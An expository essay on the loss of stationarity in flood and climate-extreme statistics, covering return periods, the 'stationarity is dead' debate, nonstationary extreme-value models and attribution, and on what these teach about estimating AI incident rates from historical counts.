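# What the loss of stationarity in hydrology and climate teaches AI risk estimation

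## Stationarity and the estimates that rest on it

A random process is stationary if its probabilities do not change over time. For most of the twentieth century, hydrologists relied on this assumption to estimate future floods from records of past ones, and engineers used the estimates to size bridges, levees and dams. Climate change and heavily altered river basins have since put the assumption in doubt, and hydrologists have had to work out what to use instead. People who estimate the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem and less time to solve it. They too would like to infer future harm from past harm, but AI systems and the ways people use them can change within months.

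### From a river record to a design flood

A streamgauge measures the height and flow of a river. An analyst takes the highest flow of each year, the annual peak, and fits a probability distribution to these peaks. The fitted curve gives the chance that the river exceeds any given flow in a single year, called the annual exceedance probability. A flow with an annual exceedance probability of 1% is the "1% flood", better known as the 100-year flood. In the 1960s the US government made it the basis of the National Flood Insurance Program, to balance protecting the public against regulating too strictly.

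US federal agencies follow a common recipe for the fitting, which England, Cohn and colleagues (2018), in *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency*, brought up to date. The analyst takes the logarithm of each annual peak and computes the mean, the standard deviation and the skewness (how lopsided the values are). These three numbers fix the shape of a curve called the log-Pearson Type III distribution. The flow Q with a chosen exceedance probability is then

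log₁₀ Q = mean + K × standard deviation

where K depends on the probability and the skewness. One or two extreme years can throw the skewness off, so the analyst averages it with a value from other rivers in the region.

The worked example is the Moose River at Victory, Vermont, which has 68 annual peaks from 1947 to 2014. The mean of the logarithms of these peaks corresponds to about 2,130 cubic feet per second. The 1% flood is about 2.6 standard deviations above that mean, at 4,957 cubic feet per second. The largest flood in the record, in 1973, reached 4,940.

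| Annual exceedance probability | Return period (years) | Estimated flow (cubic feet per second) | 95% confidence limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 3,261 | 2,933–3,826 |
| 2% | 50 | 4,422 | 3,782–6,234 |
| 1% | 100 | 4,957 | 4,131–7,735 |
| 0.2% | 500 | 6,313 | 4,929–12,850 |

The return period is the average time between exceedances of a given level. If the annual exceedance probability is constant, the return period is one divided by that probability, so a 1% chance gives 100 years. Despite the name, floods with a given return period do not come at regular intervals. The US Geological Survey explainer *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* gives the example of the Embarras River in Illinois, where the gaps between "10-year floods" ranged from 4 to 28 years.

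Nor does a 100-year flood leave a homeowner safe for most of a century. The chance that it stays away in any one year is 0.99. The chance that it stays away for 30 years running, the length of a common mortgage, is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 0.74. That leaves a 26% chance of at least one such flood. In general the chance over n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the annual exceedance probability. For the 1% flood it comes to 40% over 50 years and 63% over 100.

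Using that power assumes that each year is independent of the others and that p is the same every year. The second assumption is called stationarity. If p rose steadily from 1% to 2% during the mortgage, the chance of at least one flood would be about 36%, and no single return period would describe the house's risk.

England and colleagues state that they assumed probabilities fixed in time, although a 2008 paper had declared stationarity dead. They allow analysts with enough scientific evidence to let the curve's parameters change over time, but they did not evaluate any method for doing so. They also point out that stationarity is a property of the underlying process, not of the data. A stationary process can produce decades-long runs of wet years that look like a trend, as Slater, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Nonstationary weather and water extremes*, also stress. Analysts can just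 as easily miss a real trend, because a short record may contain too little data for a test to detect it.

### Errors that remain when the odds hold still

Even if the river is stationary, the estimate can be badly wrong because the record is short, the analyst chose the wrong curve, or the flood of interest is larger than any the gauge has recorded.

A USGS table of flood estimates for streams in Washington State shows the effect of record length. For one stream with 16 annual peaks, the 95% interval for the 1% flood runs from 2,470 to 5,440 cubic feet per second, so the upper limit is more than twice the lower. For another with 67 peaks, the interval runs from 10,900 to 14,200, so the upper limit is only about 30% above the lower. Yet even a 67-year record has about a 50% chance of containing no 1% flood (0.99 to the power 67 is 0.51).

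Even in a stable climate, a short record can also give a poor estimate because it covers an unusual stretch of years. The gauge record for Suwanee Creek in Georgia runs from 1985 to 2004. The record for the nearby Etowah River goes back to 1892 and shows that those 20 years were relatively dry and missed several large floods. When England and colleagues used the longer record to correct the shorter one, their estimate of the creek's typical annual peak rose by about a fifth.

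The choice of distribution matters little for common floods and a great deal for rare ones. England and colleagues concede that floods "do not fit any one specific known statistical distribution"; agencies use log-Pearson Type III because it performs well and because sharing one distribution keeps their estimates comparable. Asquith, Kiang and Cohn (2017) measured the effect of this choice in *Application of At-Site Peak-Streamflow Frequency Analyses for Very Low Annual Exceedance Probabilities*. Working with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is concerned with floods that have annual chances below one in a thousand, they fitted up to nine distributions to two long eastern records, from the Raritan and Potomac rivers. The fitted curves diverged as the probabilities shrank. For very rare floods, disagreement between plausible curves was generally a larger source of uncertainty than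 the limited sample of floods.

The other two errors do the most damage when an estimate extrapolates beyond the largest observed event. On the Moose River, the 0.2% flood is well above anything on record, and its upper confidence limit is 2.6 times the lower one. Those limits assume the log-Pearson curve is right, so they leave out the uncertainty that Asquith and colleagues measured. The physics may change as well, since water behaves differently once it leaves its channel. Hydrologists' one good remedy is to look for older evidence. The 1965 flood on Plum Creek in Colorado is the largest in a gauge record of less than fifty years, but historical and geological evidence suggests it may be the largest in more than 900. An analyst with only the gauge record would think such a flood far more common than it is.

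### The same reasoning applied to catastrophes

A flood estimate is a refined version of a base rate, which takes how often an event has happened in the past, per unit of time or use, as an estimate of how often it will happen. Forecasters of AI risk often start from a base rate. For example, in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, took wars, famines, epidemics, forced labor and natural disasters from Wikipedia's lists and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. He found eleven events since 1500 that had killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, which gives a base rate of about 2% a year.

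He estimated the odds of worse catastrophes by fitting a curve, much as a hydrologist would. Among events that killed more than 1% of humanity, the probability of a given death rate was roughly proportional to one divided by that rate. Catastrophes that kill 10% of humanity should therefore happen a tenth as often as those that kill 1%, which gives a probability of 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years.

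All three errors from the river example apply here. If catastrophes arrive at random and at a constant rate, a count of 11 is compatible with true rates from about 1% to nearly 4% a year. The curve fits poorly at the lower end. It implies that an event killing 0.1% of humanity happens about once every five years, but the lists contain one about every twelve years. Steinhardt suggests that a different curve may be the right one, or that historians missed many smaller disasters. The estimated rate for the worst catastrophes, 0.2% a year, corresponds to only one expected event since 1500.

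Steinhardt ran two statistical tests on the counts per decade from 1500 to 1900 and could not reject a constant rate with either. It is less clear that the rate was constant after 1900. In his wider list, which covers events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, famines fell from nine in the first half of the twentieth century to one in the second, and major wars fell from five to one. He suspects that better reporting explains much of the earlier rise, and he thinks improved food production is a plausible reason for the fall in famines.

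Steinhardt argues that a count of catastrophes since 1500 is still useful despite the technological change since then, because base rates help to identify what is actually new. Many technologies have appeared since 1500 and none has caused a catastrophe on this scale, so novelty alone is no reason to expect one. The estimate should be higher for a technology that resembles the past causes of catastrophes, which were mostly self-replicating organisms, organized groups of people and very large natural events. AI systems can copy themselves, adapt to new data and coordinate, so he expects AI to add a further 10% to the 5% chance of a 10% catastrophe over 25 years.

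This is a good answer to the claim that base rates are useless, but much of the objection still holds. Two-thirds of the resulting 15% comes from his judgment about AI and only one-third from the count. The record provides a starting point and some guidance on what to look for, but it can't determine the size of the adjustment because none of the events in it involved AI.

Steinhardt also asks whether the rate of catastrophes should be measured per year or per doubling of world economic output. Output has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900, so a constant rate per doubling would predict far more catastrophes per decade now than a constant rate per year. He doubts that the data fit a rate per doubling but leaves the question open. The choice is about how to measure exposure, the amount of use or activity during which an event could occur.

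### What can drift in an AI rate

For a river, exposure is simple, because every year offers one annual peak. For an AI system the natural measure is miles driven or queries answered, and that can multiply in a year. The number of incidents that reaches a database is a product:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

Any of these factors can drift, and so can severity, the damage that each incident does. Suppose that in one year the use of an AI assistant quadruples, its rate of harm per use halves, and the share of harms that people report doubles because of press coverage. Recorded incidents quadruple, but actual harms only double. A regulator who wants to know the total harm and a customer who wants to know whether the product is safe should draw opposite conclusions. The factors can also cancel out, so the count can stay flat while they change a lot.

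To account for unrecorded floods, England and colleagues have analysts estimate a perception threshold for each year, including years before the gauge existed. This is the smallest flood that would have left evidence an investigator could find today. The threshold usually rises further back in time, until only enormous floods would have left evidence. A century with no recorded floods then counts as a century without floods above the threshold, which is a weaker but more accurate claim than a century without floods. Collectors of AI incidents need a similar estimate but have less to base it on, because a harmful answer that nobody reports leaves nothing like the physical evidence of a large flood.

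Severity can change while everything else stays the same. The same mistake does more harm once a system can spend money or run commands than it did when the system could only produce text for a person to read. An estimate of incidents per million queries would not reflect this difference.

A capability jump is different from a rise in the incident rate. An incident rate is how often something happens per unit of exposure, and one can estimate it by counting. A capability jump is a sudden change in what a system can do, and there may be no earlier incidents to count. The closest equivalent on a river is a new dam, because the flood peaks recorded before it was built no longer represent the river's behavior. Statisticians call the date of such a shift in the level or trend of a series a change point. The federal flood guidelines exclude rivers that reservoirs have appreciably altered and places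 where a dam could fail. If AI forecasters excluded every system that had changed appreciably, they would have few left to study. Estimating incident rates and capabilities also requires different data, even though a capability jump will often change harm per use, severity and the amount of use together.

The evidence on how to make estimates under these conditions is uneven. Mathematical argument can establish what follows from an assumption, but not whether a river or an AI model satisfies it. Hydrologists have long enough records to test their models on past data, fitting a curve to some years and scoring it on others. AI incident records cover real harm but miss an unknown share of it. Researchers can repeat AI experiments and capability measurements at will, though the test conditions may differ from ordinary use. Simulations let planners try out droughts, floods or failures that have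 not happened, but the results depend on how accurate the simulator is. Case reports from engineers, insurers and water agencies describe what people decided when they stopped trusting the historical record, usually without a comparison to show whether another decision would have done better.

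## The dispute over whether stationarity is dead

In February 2008 seven hydrologists and climate scientists announced in *Science* that "stationarity is dead". The hydrologists Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, counted 1,350 papers containing the phrase by March 2014, and one containing "stationarity is alive". They took the count as a sign of how far a mistake had spread. The original seven and two others agree, in *On Critiques of 'Stationarity is Dead'* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2015), that the phrase's popularity is not evidence that it is true.

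The US Geological Survey employed three of the seven authors and two of their leading critics, Harry Lins and Timothy Cohn. Cohn later helped write the federal flood guidelines, which kept the assumption of stationarity.

### What the 2008 article declared dead

Engineers who relied on stationarity knew that their estimates contained errors. They assumed that longer records and better statistics would reduce those errors, which makes sense only if the quantity they are estimating does not change.

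People had long altered rivers with dams, drainage and cities, and planners had tools to correct for that. They also knew that climate varies naturally but judged the variation small enough to ignore. Human-caused warming was a new source of change. Warmer air carries more water vapor, which increases rainfall where winds bring moist air together. The subtropical dry belt appears to be spreading toward the poles, and shrinking glaciers and snowpacks store less water from one season to the next.

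"Stationarity Is Dead" accepted that earlier caution had been sensible, because for years rivers had not clearly left their historical range and few planners trusted climate projections. By 2008, climate models could reproduce the worldwide pattern of trends in annual streamflow, which natural variability alone was unlikely to have produced. The models also projected that runoff would change enough within the lifetime of a new dam to take rivers outside anything on record. The evidence on floods was weaker, and the paper conceded that searches for a recent change in worldwide flood frequency had given equivocal results.

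"Stationarity Is Dead" proposed replacing stationary models with ones whose probabilities change over time. Hydrologists would build these from streamgauge records, older geological evidence and the projections of several climate models. Planners would then use them to weigh the costs and benefits of a design, as they already did with stationary models.

They also argued that measurement would matter more than before. When hydrologists believed that a river's odds were fixed, they could record it for some years and then move the gauge to another river. If the odds change, hydrologists can detect the change only if the gauge keeps recording. Hirsch, one of the seven, adds in *A perspective on nonstationarity and water management* (2011) that analysts need to repeat their analysis as each record grows. He supports this with an example in which annual floods had grown in some clusters of places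 and shrunk in another.

### Trends in a process whose odds are fixed

The critics' main statistical argument is about long-term persistence, the tendency of high years to cluster together, and low years likewise, over decades or even centuries. Harold Hurst described this tendency in 1951 from records of the Nile. A process can have it and still be stationary.

One can see the effect by averaging. If years are independent, the average of k years has a standard deviation of σ/√k, where σ is the standard deviation of single years. Thirty-year averages then vary only 18% as much as single years do. In a persistent process the standard deviation falls more slowly:

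σ(k) = σ × k^(H−1)

The Hurst coefficient, H, is 0.5 for independent years and approaches 1 as persistence strengthens. Koutsoyiannis (2011), in *Hurst-Kolmogorov dynamics and uncertainty*, estimated H at 0.89 from 663 yearly minimum levels of the Nile between the seventh and thirteenth centuries. At that value, 30-year averages vary 69% as much as single years, so the river can run low for a generation even if the underlying probabilities don't change.

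Persistence also makes a record less informative than its length suggests. For estimating the long-run average, n years of persistent data are about as informative as n^(2−2H) independent years. If H is 0.9, a century of data is as informative as about two and a half independent years.

Koutsoyiannis encountered this problem in the water supply of Athens. One of the city's source rivers, the Boeoticos Kephisos, had declined for decades when a drought from 1988 to 1994 cut its flow to 44% of the earlier average. If years were independent, the driest ten-year stretch on record would have a return period of 100,000 years, but allowing for persistence reduces it to 270 years. As an alternative, he extended the downward trend into the future, but it reached zero flow by 2050. Worse, the forecast looked more certain, because the trend accounted for some of the past variation and so lowered the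 standard deviation from 70 to 55 millimeters of runoff.

Statistical tests can't reliably distinguish a real shift in a river's flow from the slow swings of a stationary process. Serinaldi, Kilsby and Lombardo (2018), in *Untenable nonstationarity*, simulated two river records, each a century long. One was random noise around a level that stepped up or down at a set date, and the other was a slice of a much longer stationary process with a Hurst exponent (H) of 0.8. Both seemed to shift around 1974. A standard change-point test and four variants that allow for dependence between years all detected a shift in both records.

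Lins and Cohn (2011) concluded in *Stationarity* that a simple model with well-understood flaws may be better than a sophisticated one that may not match reality. In such circumstances, they wrote, "humility may be more important than physics". In an earlier version of the paper, published in the proceedings *Workshop on Nonstationarity, Hydrologic Frequency Analysis, and Water Management* (edited by Olsen, Kiang and Waskom, 2010), they applied six trend tests to Northern Hemisphere temperatures from 1856 to 2004. All six gave a warming of about half a degree Celsius per century. The probability of a trend that large arising by chance was about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ if the test assumed independent years, and 7% if it allowed for both short-term and long-term persistence.

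Trends also depend on the dates chosen. Most of Alaska warmed between 1951 and 2001, but the warming came in a single jump of about 3°C in 1976–77, with slight cooling before and after. A trend line that stops short of the jump therefore shows cooling. Lins and Cohn found clusters of rising and falling flood peaks at 1,491 US stations, but no consistent direction overall. In *If Stationarity Dies, How Will We Know?*, the blogger jfleck (2009) reported a similar result from Gabriele Villarini and colleagues, who tested peak flows on 50 rivers and concluded that the end of stationarity was easier to announce than to prove.

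The temperature example also shows a weakness in this argument. When Cohn and Lins first published their test in *Nature's style* (2005), rasmus objected in *Naturally trendy?* (2005), a post on the climate science blog RealClimate, that they "pitch statistics against physics". This is a serious objection because there are strong physical reasons to expect warming. The reasoning can also be circular. Serinaldi and colleagues point out that a real shift makes a record look persistent. An analyst who estimates persistence from a record that contains the warming may therefore count part of the warming as persistence. The 7% means that chance can't be ruled out from this record alone.

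### Predictable change and unpredictable change

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari make a different objection, about what the word "nonstationary" means. They argue that rivers change all the time, and that stationarity is a property of the models people use to describe them. Before choosing a nonstationary model, an analyst should ask whether the change "can be predicted in deterministic terms", that is, as a known function of time.

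To see the reasoning behind this test, suppose that each year's flow varies around an average with standard deviation σ₁, and that the average wanders at random with standard deviation σ₂. Nobody can forecast the wandering, so a forecaster should treat it as more noise. The total standard deviation is then √(σ₁² + σ₂²), which is the same every year. Unpredictable change therefore gives a stationary model with a wider spread.

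Treating random shifts as known makes a forecaster overconfident. Koutsoyiannis generated an artificial series whose level jumped at random, on average every 50 steps. The unexplained variance was 0.04 when he treated the jumps as known and 0.38 when he treated them as random, which they were.

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari set two conditions for claiming that a change is predictable. The analyst must derive the function of time by reasoning from causes, and it must then match data not used to build the model. Many hydrologists use the word "nonstationarity" more loosely. *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric* (2026), a paper on scoring river models, cites the 2008 article and lists seasonal variation among the sources of nonstationarity, although a stationary framework can handle the regular seasonal cycle.

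Some changes do justify a nonstationary flood model, such as known growth in the paved share of a river basin, or planned dams and water withdrawals. Lins and Cohn agree, noting that urbanization may double the size of the 100-year flood. Even in these cases, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari usually prefer to correct the old data, for example by calculating what past flows would have been if a dam had already existed, and then fit a stationary model to the result.

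A nonstationary model also has more parameters, and analysts must estimate all of them from the same short record. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. A correct description of the change reduces bias, but the extra parameters increase variance. If the projected change is unreliable, both grow. Analysts can calculate how strong a trend must be before fitting it improves the estimate.

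In *Stationarity is undead*, Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) reworked three published examples (Little Sugar Creek in North Carolina, the Red River of the North, and Assunpink Creek in New Jersey) and added confidence intervals. When the shape of the trend was estimated only from the flood record, uncertainty about that shape could cancel any gain in accuracy. They would keep a stationary model with suitably wide intervals unless a well-defined mechanism drives the change and will keep driving it for the life of the structure.

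Matalas (2012), in *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity*, doubted trends of any kind. He argued that nobody can be sure a trend is real while the series continues, and that a river that does change may settle around a new average. He added that water systems have enough slack to cope with extreme stress, "at least over relatively short periods of time". That qualification matters because a dam built today has to work for decades.

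### The answer from Milly and colleagues

Milly and colleagues replied with a formula that removes part of the disagreement. They write a river's flow as

Z = a + b × z

where a and b change over time in response to causes such as warming, and z is a stationary random process. Z is then nonstationary even though z is not. They had declared the death of stationarity in quantities like Z, such as annual streamflow, and had no quarrel with the statistics that hydrologists use for z. Matalas's complaint that they had abolished the stationary random part was therefore a misunderstanding.

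Their second argument is more substantial. Thermodynamics implies that a warming climate alters the water cycle. The change may still be too small to distinguish from natural variation, so a test may well miss it (a type II error). But the change is growing, and engineers are designing for decades ahead. Analysts who have a physical reason to expect a trend should not treat a non-significant result as evidence that there is none.

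They also pointed out an inconsistency in some of their critics' arguments. Lins and Cohn had suggested that planners might recognize the added uncertainty from human influence on the climate. But if the spread of possible outcomes will be wider in future than in the past, the probability distribution changes over time, which is nonstationarity by definition. This argument is weaker against Koutsoyiannis, who held that the spread was always wider than the usual methods indicated.

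The two sides agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest. Milly and colleagues accept that extra parameters raise the variance of an estimate, that nobody should infer the future trend from the record alone, and that relying entirely on climate models would be far-fetched. Both sides want long, accurate records and accept correcting them for the effects of dams and cities. Neither side had a replacement for stationarity. Federal water agencies convened the 2010 workshop to find one, but its organizers reported that it was "not apparent" what the replacement should be, and five years later Milly and colleagues wrote that they were still looking.

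The two sides still disagree about climate projections. Koutsoyiannis denies that climate models give credible predictions at all. Milly and colleagues concede that the models' results differ widely and share biases, so they treat each projection as one sample of a possible future. Their position seems better, because how well a driver can be predicted is a matter of degree. The critics themselves count urbanization as deterministic, although it can't be predicted exactly. Their warning about trends inferred only from the historical record still holds.

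### Which changes in AI risk are predictable

The critics' test applies to AI with little alteration. A forecaster passes if they can project the cause of a change without looking at the incidents being forecast.

Usage comes closest to passing the test. Suppose that reported incidents with an AI tool rise from 100 to 200 to 400 over three years. Extending that curve gives a forecast of 800 for the fourth year. Suppose also that the company logged 1, 2 and 4 million hours of use in those years, and that its contracts and server capacity will limit use in the fourth year to about 5 million hours. The rate has been steady at 100 incidents per million hours, so the better forecast is about 500. In the formula above, hours of use are the part that changes, and the rate per hour is the stationary part.

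Past data alone could not have settled the choice between these forecasts, because a forecaster who held back the third year and predicted it from the first two would have got 400 by either method. The second is preferable on causal grounds, since more hours give more opportunities for harm and the company measured the hours separately. The forecast still fails if new customers use the tool for riskier work, and outsiders can't make it unless the company publishes its logs.

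Computing power is more like greenhouse gases as a driver. Data centers take a long time to build, so an analyst can project the supply some way ahead from construction and chip orders. But while climate scientists can use thermodynamics to link warming to water vapor, nobody has a comparable law linking computing power to harm per use. More computing power could make a system more capable of damage, but it could also be used to improve safeguards. A forecaster can therefore use these projections to argue that the incident rate is likely to change, but not to say in which direction.

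A model release, like a new dam, has a date that the developer knows in advance, so a forecaster can divide the incident record at that date whether or not a statistical test finds a change point. But an engineer can calculate a dam's effect on the flow before building it, while a developer has to measure what a new model does. Because releases are frequent, a developer can check how well its pre-release tests predicted the incidents that followed earlier releases, which is an advantage over climate scientists, who have only one planet to study.

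Much of what remains consists of trend lines fitted to incident data. A growth rate fitted to the yearly totals of an incident database has no identified driver, because it mixes use, harm per use and the share of harms that people report. A decline in harm per use also has no identified driver if nobody can trace it to a particular safeguard. Extending either trend repeats the mistake of extrapolating the decline in the Athens river's flow to zero by 2050. Until someone finds and measures the cause, forecasters should treat such changes as random and widen the range of their forecasts.

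Estimates of AI risk based on incident counts may need much wider uncertainty ranges. One fault in a widely used model can produce hundreds of reports, so 400 incidents may hold only as much information as a handful of independent events, much as a century of river flow can hold only as much as a few independent years. Hydrologists can estimate persistence from the Nile record, but a few years of AI incidents are far too short for that.

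Milly and colleagues' point about missed trends also applies to AI incidents. Suppose a new model doubles the true incident rate, so that a company would expect 10 incidents in a given amount of use before the release and 20 in the same amount after it. A standard test at the 5% level would miss the doubling more than half the time. A finding of "no significant change" therefore should not reassure anyone if the new model can do something its predecessor could not.

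Better detection depends on keeping measurements comparable, as the 2008 article urged for streamgauges. If a company changes its definition of an incident in the same month it releases a model, nobody can tell afterwards which change affected the count.

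## Extreme-value models whose parameters change over time

In Milly and colleagues' formula, Z = a + b × z, factors such as warming change a and b while z stays stationary. To calculate the chance of a rare flood with this formula, an analyst has to choose a probability distribution for z. Climate scientists and many hydrologists choose the generalized extreme-value (GEV) distribution, which describes the largest value in each year or other block of time.

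### The curve and its three parameters

The GEV has a theoretical justification. The average of many independent values tends toward a bell curve, and in a similar way the largest of many independent values tends toward a GEV, provided it settles on any fixed curve at all. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett derived this result in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko gave a rigorous proof in 1943. Under a GEV, the probability that the year's maximum is no larger than x is

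P(maximum ≤ x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

The location μ sets where the curve sits, and the maximum exceeds μ in about 63% of years. The scale σ sets how widely the maxima vary. Together, μ and σ take the place of a and b in the formula above. The shape ξ controls the tail, or how fast the odds of exceeding x fall as x grows. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/σ]}, the Gumbel distribution.

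The table shows the effect of the shape parameter at a place where rainfall on the wettest day of the year has a location parameter of 100 mm and a scale parameter of 20 mm.

| Shape ξ | Rainfall with a 10% annual chance | 1% annual chance | 0.1% annual chance | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 136 mm | 160 mm | 175 mm | 200 mm |
| 0 | 145 mm | 192 mm | 238 mm | none |
| 0.2 | 157 mm | 251 mm | 398 mm | none |

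A 50-year record contains about five days at the 10% level, where the curves differ by only 21 mm. They differ by 223 mm at the 0.1% level, which the record probably never reaches. A negative shape parameter ξ also implies that the process can never exceed μ − σ/ξ. Curves fitted to temperature extremes usually have such a limit.

### Letting the parameters follow a driver

To let the odds change, an analyst replaces a fixed parameter with a function. The simplest choice moves the location in a straight line:

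μ = μ₀ + α × G

G is a covariate, a measured driver on which the parameter depends, and α is how far the location moves for each unit of G. For climate extremes, G is usually the global mean temperature. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2020) describe in *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* how World Weather Attribution, a group that studies the influence of climate change on individual disasters, uses these models. They prefer global temperature to the calendar year because warming has accelerated and because a trend in calendar time depends more heavily on the starting date. They average the temperature over four years to remove the effect of El Niño.

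The models for heat and cold shift the location parameter and keep the scale constant. The models for rain multiply both parameters by the same factor. This factor grows exponentially with temperature, as does the amount of water vapor that air can hold. Scaling both parameters together also prevents the model from predicting negative rainfall.

Analysts usually fit the model by maximum likelihood. For a trial set of μ₀, α, σ and ξ, a computer calculates each year's curve from that year's temperature and finds how probable the observed maximum was. It multiplies these values together and repeats the calculation with other trial sets until it finds the one with the largest product. To check whether α is worth including, the analyst fits the model again without it. If α is really zero, twice the difference between the logarithms of the two products will exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.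 *On the attribution of weather events to climate change* (2023) uses this test to decide whether a record justifies a link to global temperature.

In *Design Life Level*, Rootzén and Katz (2013) fitted such a model to rainfall on the wettest winter day of each year from 1930 to 2004 at Manjimup in Western Australia, a region that has been drying. They tried linear trends in all three parameters and kept only the one in the location, which starts at about 42 mm and falls by 0.17 mm a year, with a standard error of 0.05. The scale is fixed at 8 mm and the shape at 0.15, with a standard error of 0.09 for the shape.

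That last standard error is why analysts almost always hold the shape fixed. With the estimated shape, the rainfall that has a 0.1% chance of being exceeded in a given year is 97 mm above the location. It is 68 mm above if the shape is one standard error lower, and 142 mm above if the shape is one standard error higher. Only the few largest values in a record contain much information about the tail, and giving the shape its own trend means estimating two numbers from them instead of one. *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion* (2025) treats such a trend as unrealistic for this reason. *Non-stationarities in extreme hourly precipitation over the Piave Basin, northern Italy* (2025) tested one, but the confidence interval for its slope included zero, so the study kept a shape that varies with distance from the coast but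 not with time.

Holding the scale fixed is harder to defend. Robin and Ribes (2020) used extreme heat simulated by climate models to test which parameters should vary, and concluded that both location and scale should. *A spatio-temporal statistical framework for heatwave attribution under climate change* (2026) found that the location rose with global temperature while the scale appeared to fall, so extremes became hotter but less variable. If so, a model with a constant scale would overestimate today's chance of the most extreme heat. *Statistics of Temperature Extremes and Implications for Electrical Power Infrastructure* (2026), an engineering study of France, already lets both parameters vary with Europe's average temperature.

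The theory behind the GEV assumes a process that does not change. *Extreme Value Statistics of the Total Energy in an Intermediate Complexity Model* points out that no equivalent theorem covers a changing process, so a GEV with changing parameters is only a convenient template. Mentaschi, Vousdoukas and colleagues (2016), in *The transformed-stationary approach*, stay closer to the theory. They subtract a running average from the series, divide by a running standard deviation, check that the result looks stationary, fit an ordinary GEV to it and then reverse the transformation. On wave heights, water levels and river flows, this gave results similar to the usual method without their having to guess a formula for the trend. But the running average ends with the data, so a planner who needs the odds for 2060 still needs a driver that somebody can project.

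### How much likelier a heatwave has become

Climate scientists use these models to estimate how far warming has changed the odds of an event that has just happened. They take the size of the event as a threshold and calculate

probability ratio = p₁ / p₀

where p₁ is the chance of exceeding the threshold in today's climate and p₀ is the chance in a cooler one, usually that of the late nineteenth century. Both come from the same fitted model with a different temperature put in for G.

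The ratio depends strongly on the threshold. Suppose the annual maximum temperature at a weather station has a location parameter of 30°C today and 28°C in the cooler climate, with a scale of 1.5°C and a shape of −0.25 in both. The annual chance of exceeding 31°C is 38% today and 6% in the cooler climate, so the ratio is about 6. For 33°C it is about 79. For 35°C it is infinite, because the distribution for the cooler climate has an upper limit of 34°C.

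In 2018 the Dutch station at De Bilt broke its record for the hottest daily average by 1.6°C. A GEV fitted to the years 1901–2017 implied that such a day would have been impossible in 1900. Philip and colleagues preferred to call it extremely unlikely, since the fitted distribution's upper limit depends on the assumptions of the fit. The 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest justified that caution. According to *Explaining the unexplainable* (2023), earlier studies that left the event out of their fits gave it zero probability even in the climate of 2021.

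The most recent large case is the June 2026 heatwave in western Europe. World Weather Attribution's *Fossil fuel emissions have rapidly worsened European heatwaves* (2026) estimates that daytime heat like this would have been about 10 times less likely in 2003, and night-time heat more than 100 times less likely. In June 1976, both would have been virtually impossible. The hottest days in the region are warming about three times as fast as the planet, which corresponds to an α of about 3.

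The evidence on rainfall is weaker. Storm Boris caused floods in central Europe in September 2024 that killed at least 27 people. Haufs, Bücher and Schröter (2026), in *Evidence Synthesis in Probabilistic Extreme Event Attribution*, analyzed the wettest four days of each year in two rainfall datasets covering 70 and 74 years. Their estimates suggested that warming had made such rain more likely, but every confidence interval based on observations alone included the possibility of no change. When they added ten climate models, the result depended on how they combined the sources. The effect was not significant under World Weather Attribution's existing method, but it was under a corrected version of that method and under a new one.

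They also tested the methods on artificial data with a known answer. The existing method's intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time, but they contained it in every run because they were about four times as wide as those from the better alternatives. This is a good reason to prefer the newer methods, although the artificial data followed the kind of model those methods assume.

A fitted α also includes the effect of any other cause that has risen along with temperature. Philip and colleagues report that smoothed global temperature and carbon dioxide concentration have a correlation of 0.93, so the choice between them hardly affects the result. Such a correlation is harmless when both variables stand for the same cause, but it is a problem when the other cause is local, as with air pollution and irrigation, which have influenced heat in India as much as greenhouse gases have.

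The choice of events also introduces bias. Researchers study disasters that have happened, so they rarely examine kinds that have become less common. World Weather Attribution usually leaves the event that prompted the study out of the fit, because a record-breaking value at the end of a series would steepen the trend.

### Return periods and design levels when the odds move

The return period of a flood can be defined as the expected wait until the next such flood or as the length of time in which the expected number of such floods is one. Under stationarity, these two definitions always give the same number.

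They separate once the annual chance p changes. Take a flood with a 1% chance this year, and let that chance grow by 2% a year, to 1.02% next year and 1.8% in year 30. The chance of at least one flood in 30 years is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₃₀) ≈ 34%

compared with 26% if the odds had stayed at 1%. The expected wait is

1 + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + …

which comes to about 47 years. To find the period with one expected flood, one adds up the annual chances until they total 1, which takes about 55 years. The same flood is therefore a 100-year, a 55-year or a 47-year flood, depending on the definition.

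Rootzén and Katz reject both extensions for engineering design. The expected wait depends on flood odds after the structure is no longer in use. If the odds in the example stop rising after year 30, the expected wait increases from 47 years to about 63, although the risk over a 30-year mortgage is the same. In their own example of a dike, the expected wait is 251 years if the trend continues forever and 788 if it stops after 50 years. The other definition uses the period in which one flood is expected. The chance of at least one flood in that period is about 63% (1 − 1/e) however the river changes, which is too high for designing a dam.

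They propose that designers state the years in which the structure will be in use and the acceptable chance of failure over that whole period. The level that satisfies both is the design life level. For their dike, the 5% level for 2015–2064 is 11.5 meters. Assuming that the odds of 2015 would persist gives 10.9 meters. In the mortgage example, keeping the 30-year risk at 26% means building for a flood whose chance in the first year is about 0.74%, not 1%.

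A variant caps the risk in each year instead of the total risk. For the same dike, a level of 12.0 meters keeps the chance below 0.1% every year. This variant suits an operator who must meet an annual safety standard, but a cap on total risk is easier to explain to someone deciding whether to pay for the dike.

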